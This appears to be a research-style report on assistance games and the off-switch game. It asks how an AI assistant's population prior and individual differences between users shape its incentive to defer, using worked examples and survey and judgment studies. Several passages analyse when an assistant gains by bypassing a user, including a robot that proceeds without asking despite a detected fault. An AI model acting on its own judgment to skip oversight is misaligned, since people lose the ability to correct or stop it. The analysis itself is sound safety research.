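# Knowing What People Want and Knowing What This User Wants: Population Priors and an AI Assistant's Reason to Defer

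## Two kinds of uncertainty about what a user wants

An AI assistant built on a large language model works for one person at a time, but almost everything it knows about human preferences comes from text that other people wrote. That text gives it a fair idea of what people generally want. Researchers disagree about whether this is enough for an assistant to act for a particular person without asking her anything or giving her a chance to object. The answer depends largely on how much people differ.

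Suppose a user asks an assistant to tidy a folder she shares with four colleagues. The folder holds eleven copies of one report under slightly different names. Most people who make this request want the duplicates deleted, and an assistant trained on years of office correspondence and computer advice has good grounds for expecting that, but not for expecting that this particular user wants the same. She may be keeping the old copies because a colleague's spreadsheet links to them, or because an auditor will ask for them.

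Developers already worry about cases like this. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. Under the spec, the assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. But Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, who analysed 290 public reports of AI coding agents damaging or leaking files, note that frequent requests for permission burden users and delay the work.

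The user in the example is the assistant's *principal*, the particular person it is acting for. The assistant's *population prior* is what it expects of a new user based on what it knows about people in general.

### The assistance game

The main theoretical setting for this problem is the assistance game, a model in which a person and a machine share the person's payoff but only the person knows what that payoff is. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of its originators, explained on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, that the machine has to learn this shared goal by interacting with the person.

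The best-known version comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning is a technique for inferring what someone wants by watching what she does. The paper changes it in two ways. First, a robot that watches someone fetch coffee every morning should learn to bring her coffee, not to want coffee for itself. Second, a person who knows that the robot is watching can teach it, by explaining things or by doing the task in a more instructive way than she would alone. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, also credit the idea to an earlier paper by Fern and others (2014) on decision problems with a hidden goal.

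At the start of the game, a parameter θ, which fixes what the person wants, is drawn from a probability distribution that both players know. Only the person observes θ. The person and the robot then act, see each other's actions, and both receive the reward that θ determines. In the folder example, θ would represent how much this user values having the duplicates deleted. The distribution is the population prior, so the basic game already contains a population and an individual drawn from it.

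Laidlaw and colleagues built a large game of this form in Minecraft, where players build with blocks. Their assistant helps a person build a house from a plan that only the person can see, out of about 10^400 possible plans. The assistant trains on many houses and is tested on new ones. Digging out a foundation requires very little knowledge of the particular plan, while adding the final decorations requires specific information about it. General knowledge of houses therefore helps the assistant more with some tasks than with others.

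If the robot can get no further evidence about θ, its best policy is to act as if θ equalled the mean of its beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for a version of the game in which the robot first learns and then works alone. In their example, a user wants some mixture of paperclips and staples, θ is the weight she puts on each paperclip, and 1 − θ is the weight on each staple. The robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. If every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the mean is 1/2. Fifty of each then scores 50 and either extreme scores 45, so the robot makes the mixed batch. If the robot first watches the user make two staples by hand, and this implies that her θ is below 1/3, the mean drops to 1/6. Ninety staples then score 75 and the mixed batch still scores 50, so the robot makes staples instead.

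In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell states that if uncertainty about the objective cannot be resolved, a designer can replace it with a single average objective and lose nothing. This no longer works if more evidence may come in, because the machine may have reason to wait for it or go and get it.

Russell, a co-author of the 2016 paper, set out the principles that usually accompany these games in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it is initially uncertain about what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Slides from one of his talks, hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2017), use "human values" instead of "preferences". "Preferences" suits the present problem better, because "human values" can sound like something everybody shares.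 The second principle still leaves open whether the machine is uncertain about people in general or about the person in front of it. This hardly matters for a household robot that starts out knowing nothing. It matters for a language model because text is a record of human behaviour, and the model has learned from an enormous amount of it before its first user arrives.

The assistance game describes an ideal, and developers generally do not train assistants this way. They usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for responses that human raters like. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this method does not encourage a model to stay uncertain about a user's goals. Hadfield-Menell called assistance games "first and foremost" an analytical tool, and this report uses them that way.

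### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Statisticians face the same structure when they combine medical trials. The true effect of a treatment may differ between trials because the patients or the doses differ, and a doctor wants to know what to expect in the next hospital. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, treat each trial's true effect as a draw from a distribution with its own mean and variance. With people in place of trials, this becomes a model of an assistant meeting a new user. Hierarchical choice models, which researchers fit to survey answers, have the same two levels.

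Let m be the average preference in the population. This user's preference is

θ = m + u,

where u is her personal departure from the average. Across people, u averages zero and has variance τ², the *between-person spread*. The assistant does not know m exactly either. It has an estimate, and the error in that estimate has variance s². If the error has nothing to do with how unusual this user happens to be, the variances add, and the assistant's uncertainty about a new user is

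Var(θ) = τ² + s².

The formula is standard for predicting a new case. *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses*, a methods paper on the same statistical model, derives the identical sum for the true effect in the next study.

More text reduces only s². Suppose the assistant has learned the preferences of n people, chosen at random and observed without error. Then s² equals τ²/n, and the total is τ²(1 + 1/n). The total is 2τ² after one person, 1.1τ² after ten, and one part in a million above τ² after a million. Nearly all the reduction comes early, and no amount of text takes the total below τ². Real text is a worse source than this because the people who write a great deal are not a random sample, and collecting more text from them does not average out that bias.

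Facts about the user work differently. If the assistant learns that she is an accountant, it can treat her as a draw from accountants rather than from everybody, and accountants may resemble one another more closely in how they handle old files. The part of the original τ² that came from differences between occupations no longer applies, which leaves only the variation among accountants. Such facts reduce the variance on average, but not always. Accountants might be more divided about duplicates than the public is, and then learning her occupation would leave the assistant less sure than before. These facts can come from the user's own words, her earlier sessions or the names of the files in the folder. The variance that remains after the assistant has used all its information is its *residual uncertainty* about her.

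### What a "sharp" prior can mean

When we say that a model trained on so much text has a sharp prior about what people want, we could mean two things. The assistant may know the distribution of preferences precisely (small s), or the distribution may itself be narrow, with people wanting much the same thing (small τ).

An example with invented numbers shows how much the two can differ. Each person has a score, which is positive if she wants the duplicates deleted and negative if she wants them kept. The assistant's best estimate of the average score is 1, and both kinds of uncertainty follow a normal distribution.

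| Population | Uncertainty about the average (s) | Spread between people (τ) | Chance that a new user wants the duplicates kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied, average roughly known | 0.5 | 1 | 19% |
| Varied, average known exactly | 0 | 1 | 16% |
| Uniform, average roughly known | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4% |
| Uniform, average known exactly | 0 | 0.25 | about 1 in 30,000 |

Perfect knowledge of the average lowers the risk of deleting files that the user wanted from 19% to only 16% in the varied population, but nearly eliminates it in the uniform population. An assistant in the second row has a sharp prior in the first sense, but it will still be wrong about one user in six if it always deletes.

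Higgins and colleagues make the same point with two sets of trials. The first contains eight real trials of a treatment for critically ill patients, with no detectable variation between the true effects. The second contains 80 trials that they constructed with widely scattered results. Both sets give the same estimated average effect and the same standard error, the usual measure of how precisely an average is known. A doctor who saw only those two figures could not tell a treatment that works alike everywhere from one that helps in some places and harms in others. Zhang, Heck and colleagues, in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, report that even experts confuse the precision of an estimate with the predictability of individual outcomes.

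The assistant may also be wrong about the spread, since it has to estimate τ as well as m, and the sum τ² + s² takes τ as given. *Report tau or exp(tau)* notes that a prediction interval, the range in which the next case should fall, does not convey the often considerable uncertainty in the estimate of τ. Suppose people differ as in the second row of the table, but the assistant has learned the spread in the fourth. It will put the chance that a user wants her duplicates kept at about 1 in 30,000, when the true figure is 16%. Its beliefs are then not *calibrated*, meaning that its stated probabilities do not match the actual frequencies. In the extreme case it has a *misspecified prior*, one that gives the truth no probability or far too little. Reading more text might not expose the mistake, since text could reflect the typical preference accurately and still underrepresent the unusual ones.

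A population's variance can also be misleading about its shape. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes users who fall into separate clusters, with few users near the average that lies between them. If 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want careful caveats, an assistant that aims at the average may suit neither group. An assistant that knows the exact proportions can do better by giving direct answers, but it will then disappoint the 40% who want caveats.

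### Two starting positions

On one view, an assistant with a good enough prior about what people want does not need to defer to the user. People agree about a great deal, so a model trained on the writing of millions may predict a user's wishes about as well as she could state them, and she may be hurried or mistaken when she objects. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) summarises a result that gives this view some support. It comes from the off-switch game, a small assistance game in which a robot can act at once or leave a person free to stop it. A robot that is too certain of what the person wants, and knows her to be irrational, has less incentive to leave the decision to her. The result also gives some cause for worry to those who want machines to stay correctable. If an assistant's willingness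 to accept correction depends on uncertainty, and training on text removes that uncertainty, then the training may also remove the willingness.

The opposing view holds that individual variation preserves the reason to defer. Gârbacea argues that the "average user" for whom current methods train a model represents no real person particularly well. Under the two-level model, reading more about people in general would not fix this, because even if the assistant knew the population perfectly, its uncertainty about what the next user wants would still include τ².

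Each view depends on quantities that the model leaves open. A large spread supports the second view only if it changes what the assistant should do. For example, the assistant should delete duplicate files both for a user who mildly wants them gone and for one who badly does. The spread must also remain after the assistant has learned what it can about the user without asking. On the other side, even a low chance of error may justify a question when the files have no backup. The question is whether, given all this, a user can expect to do better by her own preferences if the assistant lets her decide than if it acts on its best guess. That expected gain is the assistant's *incentive to defer*, written Δ.

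## How differences between people give an assistant a reason to defer

The off-switch game is the simplest setting in which to calculate Δ. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues designed it in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) to study whether a robot would let a person turn it off. It also fits an assistant that could either delete some files or check with the user first. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) treats the game as a model of any decision that a machine could leave to a person.

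### Act, wait or switch off

The assistant is considering one action, such as deleting the duplicates in the shared folder. The action is worth U to this user relative to leaving the folder alone, so U is positive if she is better off with the duplicates gone and negative if she is better off keeping them. She knows U, but the assistant has only a probability distribution over it. When the assistant has just met her, that distribution is its population prior.

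The assistant moves first. It can act at once, tell her what it proposes and wait, or switch itself off, which in the folder example means dropping the task. If it waits, she either allows the action or stops it. Waiting carries no penalty in this version of the game.

| Assistant's move | User's move | Payoff to both |
|---|---|---|
| Act | None | U |
| Propose and wait | Allow | U |
| Propose and wait | Stop | 0 |
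| Switch off | None | 0 |

If the assistant has to decide alone, it should act when the average value E[U] is positive and switch off when it is negative. Its best guess is therefore worth max(E[U], 0). Now suppose that it waits for a user who always chooses correctly. She allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average. The incentive to defer is the difference:

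Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

When E[U] is positive, the default is to act. Waiting then changes the outcome only for users with a negative U, and it replaces their loss with zero. So

Δ = Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0],

which is the share of users for whom the action is bad, multiplied by their average loss. When E[U] is negative, the default is to do nothing, and Δ is the share of users who would have benefited, multiplied by their average gain. In both cases Δ equals the smaller of the two products.

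Theorem 1 of *The Off-Switch Game* follows directly. Neither product can be negative, so an assistant never does worse on average by waiting for a user who chooses correctly. If the assistant gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, both products are positive, and waiting is strictly better than either alternative. This holds however confident the assistant is, so one that is 99.9% sure the user wants the duplicates deleted still has a reason to wait, although it may be very small.

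Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information cannot make a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Here the information is the user's choice, which reveals whether U is positive or negative. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that a machine might not value learning in the way the result requires, and that even one that does might not be certain of learning what people actually prefer. The second problem arises whenever users make mistakes, since a user may wrongly stop an action she would have been glad of.

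### How many users object, and how much they lose

Because Δ is a product, it isn't necessarily small when most users agree. Suppose that if the assistant deletes the duplicates, 1% of users lose something they can't replace, a loss of 1,000 each, and everyone else gains 20. The average user gains 9.8, so the assistant's best guess is to delete, but Δ is 1% of 1,000, or 10.

By comparison, an assistant might be considering changing the font in a report. If 40% of users dislike the new font and lose 1 each, and the other 60% gain 2 each, the average gain is 0.8. Acting is again the best guess, but Δ is only 0.4. Users are far more divided about the font than about the files, yet the incentive to defer is 25 times larger for the files.

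Who benefits from deferring depends on what the assistant would do by default. If the 99% gained only 5 each from the deletion, the average would be −5.05 and the assistant would leave the folder alone. Δ would then be 99% of 5, or 4.95. Deferring would still help, but the benefit would now go to the majority, who would otherwise miss out because the assistant was protecting the few.

These examples weaken the argument that an assistant need not defer once it can predict users' wishes well. An assistant that predicts correctly 99% of the time can gain more from deferring than one that is right 60% of the time. Wängberg and colleagues allow any distribution of U, but for a user who always chooses correctly, their analysis depends only on the probability that the action is good, the average gain when it is good and the average loss when it is bad.

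### The case of a normal distribution

To see how Δ depends on the spread of preferences, suppose U follows a normal distribution with mean μ ≥ 0 and standard deviation σ > 0. The default is then to act, because μ is not negative. We can write U = μ + σZ, where Z is a standard normal variable. The action is bad for the user when Z is below −μ/σ, which happens with probability Φ(−μ/σ). Here Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below x, and φ(x) is the height of its curve at x.

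Δ is the average of −U over those bad cases, counting all other cases as zero. The μ part of U contributes −μΦ(−μ/σ). The σZ part contributes σφ(μ/σ), because the integral of zφ(z) from minus infinity to −k is −φ(k). Adding the two gives

Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ).

The formula uses absolute values, so it also covers negative μ. In that case the default is to do nothing, and the same calculation applies to the users who would have gained. The table uses μ = 1.

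| Spread (σ) | Share of users for whom the action is bad | Their average loss | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 1.28 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.53 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.19 | 0.004 |

Halving the spread from 1 to 0.5 cuts Δ by a factor of about twenty, because fewer users object and those who object lose less. Δ also falls as the mean moves away from zero in either direction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot both effects and show Δ going to zero as the spread does.

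Assuming a normal distribution is convenient, but it can make near-consensus look safer than it is. If μ is 1 and the action is bad for 1% of users, a normal distribution implies that those users lose only about 0.15 each on average, so it cannot represent a case where they lose 1,000 each. Wängberg and colleagues object that normally distributed beliefs are often not a natural assumption, and deleting files that have no backup is a good example. A developer who fitted a normal curve to typical users could badly underestimate Δ.

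### What better knowledge of the population removes

In the two-level model, an assistant's uncertainty about a new user has variance τ² + s². Replacing σ² with this sum shows how much of Δ remains as the assistant learns about people in general. We set both the average value of the action and τ to 1.

With s = 2, σ is about 2.24 and Δ is about 0.48. Δ falls to 0.20 when s is 1 and to 0.11 when s is 0.5. When s is 0, the assistant knows the population perfectly, and the remaining 0.083 comes entirely from τ.

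These figures assume that the average is 1, which an assistant that starts with s = 2 cannot know in advance. It might learn that the average is 3, in which case very few users would object and Δ would almost vanish, or that the average is close to zero, where Δ is about 0.40. The mean remaining incentive, weighted by the probability of each average it might discover, is 0.084, almost the same as before. So if letting the user decide was worth 0.48 at the start, complete knowledge of the population would supply about 0.40 of that, and the other 0.08 could come only from something specific to this user.

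Both starting positions are therefore partly right. Training on text can remove most of an assistant's incentive to defer, about five-sixths of it with these numbers. The remaining sixth exists because people differ, and would be far smaller if they differed less. With τ = 0.25, an assistant with perfect knowledge of the population would have a Δ of about 0.000002, which even a trivial inconvenience of asking would outweigh.

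### A designer who knows the customers but not the customer

In one part of their paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who programs a robot for a customer she has never met. She knows from market research how preferences vary across the customer base, and she expects the customer to give the robot a noisy indication of what he wants. They model both the preferences and the noise as normally distributed.

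The designer could make the robot more willing to defer by exaggerating its doubt. For instance, she could program it to treat the customer's indication as less reliable than it is, which would raise Δ. But the robot is most valuable to customers when the spread of its beliefs equals that of the true posterior, the distribution correctly calculated from the market research and the customer's indication. If the noise in the indication has the same variance as the customer base, for example, the true posterior has half that variance. Excess doubt makes the robot less useful, and the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from.

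Extra doubt can do harm even when waiting has no downside, because the assistant still has to decide what to propose. Suppose it can either delete duplicates or archive them, and that 90% of users want them deleted and 10% want them archived. The right choice is worth 1, the wrong one −1, and a stopped proposal 0. If the assistant proposes deletion and waits, 90% of users accept and the rest stop it, for an average of 0.9. If it is so doubtful that it picks a proposal at random, users stop half of its proposals and the average is 0.5.

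Too little doubt causes a different problem. In the earlier example, the assistant estimates the spread at 0.25 when it is really 1. It therefore values the user's decision at about 0.000002, when the true value is 0.083, more than 40,000 times larger. In the bare game it would still wait, because waiting has no drawback and any positive Δ is enough. In practice, the slightest drawback to asking, or the slightest doubt about the user's judgement, would lead it to act alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should represent the uncertainty accurately, because overconfidence makes a machine hard to correct, while too little confidence makes it ineffective.

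### What the user has to know

This argument holds only if the user's decision depends on U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast the user with lightning that might strike the robot and shut it down. If the action goes ahead with probability p regardless of its value, waiting is worth p × E[U]. This is never more than the assistant would get by acting on its best guess, so it has no reason to defer.

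Deferring to a careful and rational user can also gain nothing if she knows no more than the assistant does. Suppose deleting the duplicates is harmless unless an auditor asks for them next year, and she and the assistant both put the chance of this at 10%. The assistant is uncertain about U, and the stakes may be high, but the user would weigh the same odds and reach the same decision.

The formula for Δ needs only a small change to allow for this. Let V be the value that the user expects from the action, given everything she knows, and suppose for now that this includes everything the assistant knows. She allows the action when V is positive, so

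Δ = E[max(V, 0)] − max(E[V], 0).

Only the variation in V counts toward Δ. In the example with an average of 1 and a total variance of 5, suppose differences in taste account for 1 of the variance and facts that neither party knows account for the other 4. Then Δ is 0.083. It is 0.48 only if the user can resolve all of the variance, as she could when the 4 came from the assistant's uncertainty about the population average. She may not know that average either, but she doesn't need to, because she knows her own preference.

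Differences in taste usually meet this condition, since a user generally knows whether she likes to keep old copies, but she may not know which of two file formats she would prefer if she has never used either. Differences in circumstances can also meet it, even where tastes are identical. For example, the user may know that a colleague's spreadsheet links to the old copies, something the assistant does not know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in a footnote that a robot with exact knowledge of a person's preferences could still choose an action she knows to be disastrous, because it lacks some crucial fact that she has.

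Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) state the condition in general form in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their version of the game, each side sees only part of the situation. They call one side's observations redundant if they add nothing about the situation to what the other side has observed. If the user's observations are redundant, there is a best joint plan in which the assistant never waits for her, and if the assistant's are redundant, there is one in which it always waits. Neither result requires anyone to know the whole situation. A user's knowledge of her own taste is redundant only if the assistant knows that taste as well as she does, and it can't learn this from knowing the population while people differ.

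### When the assistant knows something too

In the original game, the user knows everything the assistant knows, as well as her own preferences. An assistant that has just read a large folder or a codebase will often know things she does not. Garber and colleagues show with a small example that the assistant may then be right to bypass even a perfectly rational user.

The user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works properly on just one version, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code has a payoff of zero, and running it has the following payoffs.

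| | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| User on version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User on version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose that the assistant always asks "shall I run it?" and waits. A user on version 1.0 faces an average payoff of −1 and refuses, while a user on version 2.0 faces an average of +2 and accepts. The assistant and user then get 1 on average. This rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits only when the code is modern, because users on version 1.0 now get the legacy code they would have refused, and the harm to users on version 2.0 is small.

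The two could do better by talking. If the assistant says which kind of code it has and then waits, the user runs the code only when it matches her system, and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant that can communicate everything it has observed can always defer without loss. If the user can instead tell the assistant everything she has observed, it never needs to wait for her. This is fairly encouraging for assistants that work in ordinary language, because they can explain a proposal before asking for approval. However, they can't always communicate everything they observed, since a user will not read a full account of what an assistant found in ten thousand files.

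Between these extremes, the effects of information are hard to predict. An assistant that knows less does not always defer more. In an example from Garber and colleagues, half the users are novice programmers and half are experts, and each user knows which she is. The assistant offers to fix the bugs in her code, at the risk of introducing new ones.

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
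| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

If the assistant can count the bugs accurately, the best plan is to go ahead when there are many, since everyone benefits, and otherwise to wait. Now suppose it can't tell "some" from "many". Going ahead gives an expert an average of +0.5 over those two cases, so it is good for both kinds of user on average. With this worse information, the assistant defers less, because it now also goes ahead when there are only some bugs, and experts in that case lose 1.

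Giving the user more information can also reduce deference. A variant of the file example has three versions of the operating system (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0) and two types of code.

| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

A user who can see only the first digit of her version refuses whenever it is 1, and the assistant's best plan is to wait for her decision on both types of code. If she can see the full number, she refuses only on version 1.0. Type A code would have helped her on that version, so waiting with type A would only let her turn down something useful. The assistant therefore runs type A code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

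Limited communication can have the same effect. In another of their examples, the assistant always defers if it can't send any messages. If it can send two different messages, it defers only in situations that can be made arbitrarily rare. With three, which are enough to report everything it has seen, it can always defer again. Removing some of the user's messages can also make the assistant defer less.

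These examples show that a better-informed user or a less-informed assistant does not always lead to more deference, but Garber and colleagues leave open whether such cases are common in practice. In each example, the plan with less waiting is the best one available under the game's payoffs. Garber and colleagues add that this is not always reassuring, because a payoff function may leave out part of what the user cares about.

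In many of these examples, the user learns something from being asked. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, examines a case where she learns nothing from it. A warehouse robot plans to pull an item off a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that the shelf's bracket has partly collapsed, but the operator cannot see this. For an operator who cares about damage, the move is worth 430 if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is not. She puts the chance of a fault at 30%, which gives an expected value of +49, so she would approve the move if asked. The robot predicts this and goes ahead without asking, because a request would lower the payoff by 100 without changing the decision. The stack most likely falls.

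If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a fault, she would stop it. The robot still does not know whether its operator minds or would want the item pulled down regardless, and Tong gives these equal odds. On that shared understanding, asking is worthwhile if the probability that she minds is above 100/840, or about 12%. If only 5% of operators minded, a robot that knew nothing else about its operator would do better on average to go ahead without asking, even though it knew the bracket was broken.

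## How much people differ, and whether the difference reverses the decision

Differences between people give an assistant a reason to defer only if some users want the opposite of its default. Suppose that deleting the duplicates is worth between 1 and 5 to each user, with every value in that range equally common. Some users gain much more than others, but none lose, so Δ (the share of users who lose multiplied by their average loss) is zero. If every value were 2 lower, the range would be −1 to 3 and the variance would be the same, but a quarter of users would lose an average of 0.5 each, so Δ would be 0.125.

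Besides the spread between people, we therefore need to know how many people fall beyond the point where the best decision changes, which we can't get from measures of variance. In surveys, the same person gives different answers on different days, so the raw spread of answers includes some variation unrelated to lasting preferences.

### How much of an answer is particular to the person

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) separated lasting differences between people from day-to-day variation in each person's answers. They wanted to know whether a language model can stand in for a particular survey respondent, which depends on how much of a person's answer anyone could predict. One of their four datasets, Twin-2K-500, covers 2,058 people who answered more than 500 questions in four rounds. The last round repeated some earlier questions, and the analysis uses 49 that people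 answered twice, typically about four weeks apart.

A question's item mean is the average of everyone's answers to it. Ahn and colleagues divide the difference between a person's answer and the item mean into three parts. Suppose a survey asks people to rate, from 0 to 100, the idea that an assistant should delete duplicate files without asking. The item mean is 60, and one user answers 30.

| Part of the departure | Share of variance in Twin-2K-500 | In the invented example |
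|---|---|---|
| General tendency | 6.4% | −5, because she gives most things lower ratings than other people do |
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% | −23, because she dislikes this idea in particular |
| Noise | 38.8% | −2, which would be different if she answered again next month |

The general tendency and the person-by-item signal are both stable, and together they make up 61.2% of the variance around item means. The person-by-item signal is about 8.5 times as large as the general tendency. Ahn and colleagues illustrate it with someone who, compared to most people, likes jazz but dislikes cilantro. Knowing whether she is generally enthusiastic or hard to please would not help much in predicting either preference.

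Noise in survey answers makes people look more different than they are. If the answers have a standard deviation of 1 and 61.2% of their variance is stable, the lasting preferences behind them have a standard deviation of about 0.78. In the earlier example with a normal distribution and an average value of 1, this correction lowers Δ from 0.083 to 0.037. A developer who treated all the disagreement in the survey as lasting would therefore estimate an incentive to defer more than twice as large as the corrected one.

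A general tendency also can't change which of two options a person prefers. Suppose people rate deleting duplicates at 70 on average and archiving them at 60. A user who rates everything 15 points below average gives them 55 and 45, and still prefers deletion. Only the person-by-item signal can reverse that order. The variances reported in Ahn and colleagues' paper imply that this signal has a standard deviation of about 19 points out of 100. If it is normally distributed and independent across options, about 36% of people would prefer the less popular of two options whose average ratings are 10 points apart. This falls to 14% for a gap of 30 points and 3% for a gap of 50. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the survey questions were not alternatives in any real decision. But they suggest that an option can be clearly more popular on average and still be the wrong choice for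 a large minority.

### What language models recover

Ahn and colleagues tested how well language models predict these differences from a persona, a description of a person based on her demographics, personality measures and earlier survey answers. In Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini recovered about a third of the general tendency but only about a tenth of the person-by-item signal. People's own earlier answers to the same questions, which the model did not see, recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal, so most of what the model missed was stable rather than noise.

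The results from all four datasets are below. "Variance explained" refers to people's departures from the average answer, and the last column compares the spread of the model's predictions with the spread of human answers.

| Dataset | Content | Variance explained | Spread of predictions relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | Survey with repeated questions | 5.3% | 0.58 |
| Megastudy | 18 studies with people from the same pool | 4.4% | 0.63 |
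| SocSci210 | 210 social science experiments | 1.8% | 0.49 |
| ANES | 2016 election survey | 10.8% | 0.99 |

In every dataset, predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model's predictions, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The personas did contain some information. When Ahn and colleagues swapped the Megastudy predictions between participants, the variance explained fell from 4.4% to almost nothing. Predictions from an empty persona explained 0.1%, and those from demographics alone explained 2.2%. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better than GPT-4.1 in the Megastudy, although later models might.

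Recovery also varied by subject. The model recovered 13.4 percentage points of the variance as person-by-item signal on ten questions about support for public policies, but only 0.4 points on 29 other questions, even though people's stable differences were almost as large on those. A persona may help more with political questions because it contains more related information, but Ahn and colleagues can't tell whether the personas lack the relevant facts or the model fails to use them. A simple regression on the same records explained 15.4% of the variance in Twin-2K-500, about three times as much as the model. Unlike the model, though, the regression had learned from other people's answers to the same questions.

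In three of the four datasets, the model's predictions varied much less than human answers did. Part of this gap is harmless, because human answers include noise. In Twin-2K-500, stable preferences would have about 0.78 times the spread of the raw answers, and the predictions had 0.58 times. A developer who estimated τ from these simulated people would therefore get roughly three-quarters of its true value. In the earlier example, this would reduce the estimate of Δ from its true value of 0.083 to about 0.030. The predictions also had the wrong shape, which adds further error because Δ depends on the tail of the distribution. In the Megastudy, they often did not lean in the same direction as human answers, even after allowing for the narrower spread.

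Training a model further on people's actual answers (fine-tuning) did not solve the problem. In the Megastudy, it widened the spread of predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the person-by-item signal that the model recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points of the variance. In Twin-2K-500, that signal fell from 5.7 to 0.5 points. The fine-tuned Megastudy model varied its answers about as much as people do, but matched them less well to the right people. In the two-level model, this is like having a better estimate of τ and a worse estimate of u. The better estimate of τ could still help an assistant decide whether to ask, since the value of asking depends on τ. But the fine-tuned model also predicted average answers less well, so its estimate of m was worse too.

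### Different emphasis and opposite taste

*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) tests directly for reversals, using ten public datasets in which about 20,000 people judged faces, artworks, photographs and jokes. It places each item on a set of shared axes, such as abstract to figurative for paintings, and compares several models of how people use them. In the population model, everyone uses the axes in the same way. In the reweighting model, people differ in how much they care about each axis, but they all prefer the same end. The reversal model also allows people to prefer opposite ends. The most flexible model adds personal reactions to single items that the axes can't express.

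Higashi trained the models on one group of people, then used a few judgments from each new person to predict the rest of that person's judgments. If the reversal model predicts better than the reweighting model, people differ in more than how much weight they give each consideration.

Differences in emphasis can still reverse a decision when the options involve a trade-off. Suppose everyone wants a summary to be both complete and brief. One draft scores 3 for completeness and 1 for brevity, and the other scores 1 and 2. A user who gives both qualities a weight of 1 prefers the first draft, by 4 to 3. A user who gives completeness a weight of 0.4 and brevity a weight of 1 prefers the second, by 2.4 to 2.2. If one draft were better on both counts, no difference in emphasis could change the choice.

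The main results are below. "Opposed overall" means that a person's weights, taken across all the axes together, point away from the population's.

| Items | Raters | Improvement from allowing reversal (in correlation) | Raters opposed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (London Set) | 2,501 | 0.003 or less | 1.6% |
| Artworks (LAPIS) | 553 | 0.021 | 9.6% |
| Some of the same artworks, other raters | 129 | 0.007 | 3.1% |
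| Photographs (EVA) | 175 | 0.020 | None |

For faces, differences in emphasis were generally enough to explain how people's ratings differed. In another dataset, where 60 people each rated 5,500 faces for attractiveness, nobody was opposed overall. Higashi's simulations showed that the method would have detected people with reversed tastes if their differences had been as large as the differences in emphasis. But the reversal model did slightly better on two face datasets, and Higashi could not explain why.

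For the LAPIS artworks, allowing reversal improved the predictions. Most of the variation between raters lay along one direction, from abstract to figurative works, and 28% of raters fell on the opposite side from the population. Only 9.6% were opposed overall, because many people who preferred abstract works still agreed with the majority in other ways. The raters formed a single continuous distribution rather than two camps, and its centre was only 0.62 standard deviations from the point of indifference. A normal distribution centred there would put 27% of people on the other side, very close to the 28% Higashi found.

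Photographs were an intermediate case. Nobody in the EVA dataset was opposed overall, but 29% of raters were on the opposite side of the main axis from the majority. They preferred still lifes and close-ups, while the majority preferred landscapes and architecture. A second photograph dataset showed almost no benefit from allowing reversal.

Shared taste was weakest for jokes. Among 11,067 raters, the average rating predicted an individual's ratings with a correlation of 0.34. Yet the reversal model improved on the reweighting model by only 0.004 to 0.007. Low agreement alone therefore doesn't show that many people have opposite tastes. The result for jokes is less secure than the one for faces, however, because the reweighting model learns its own axes from the data and can fit some reversals. For faces, Higashi also had a direct check of each person's weights.

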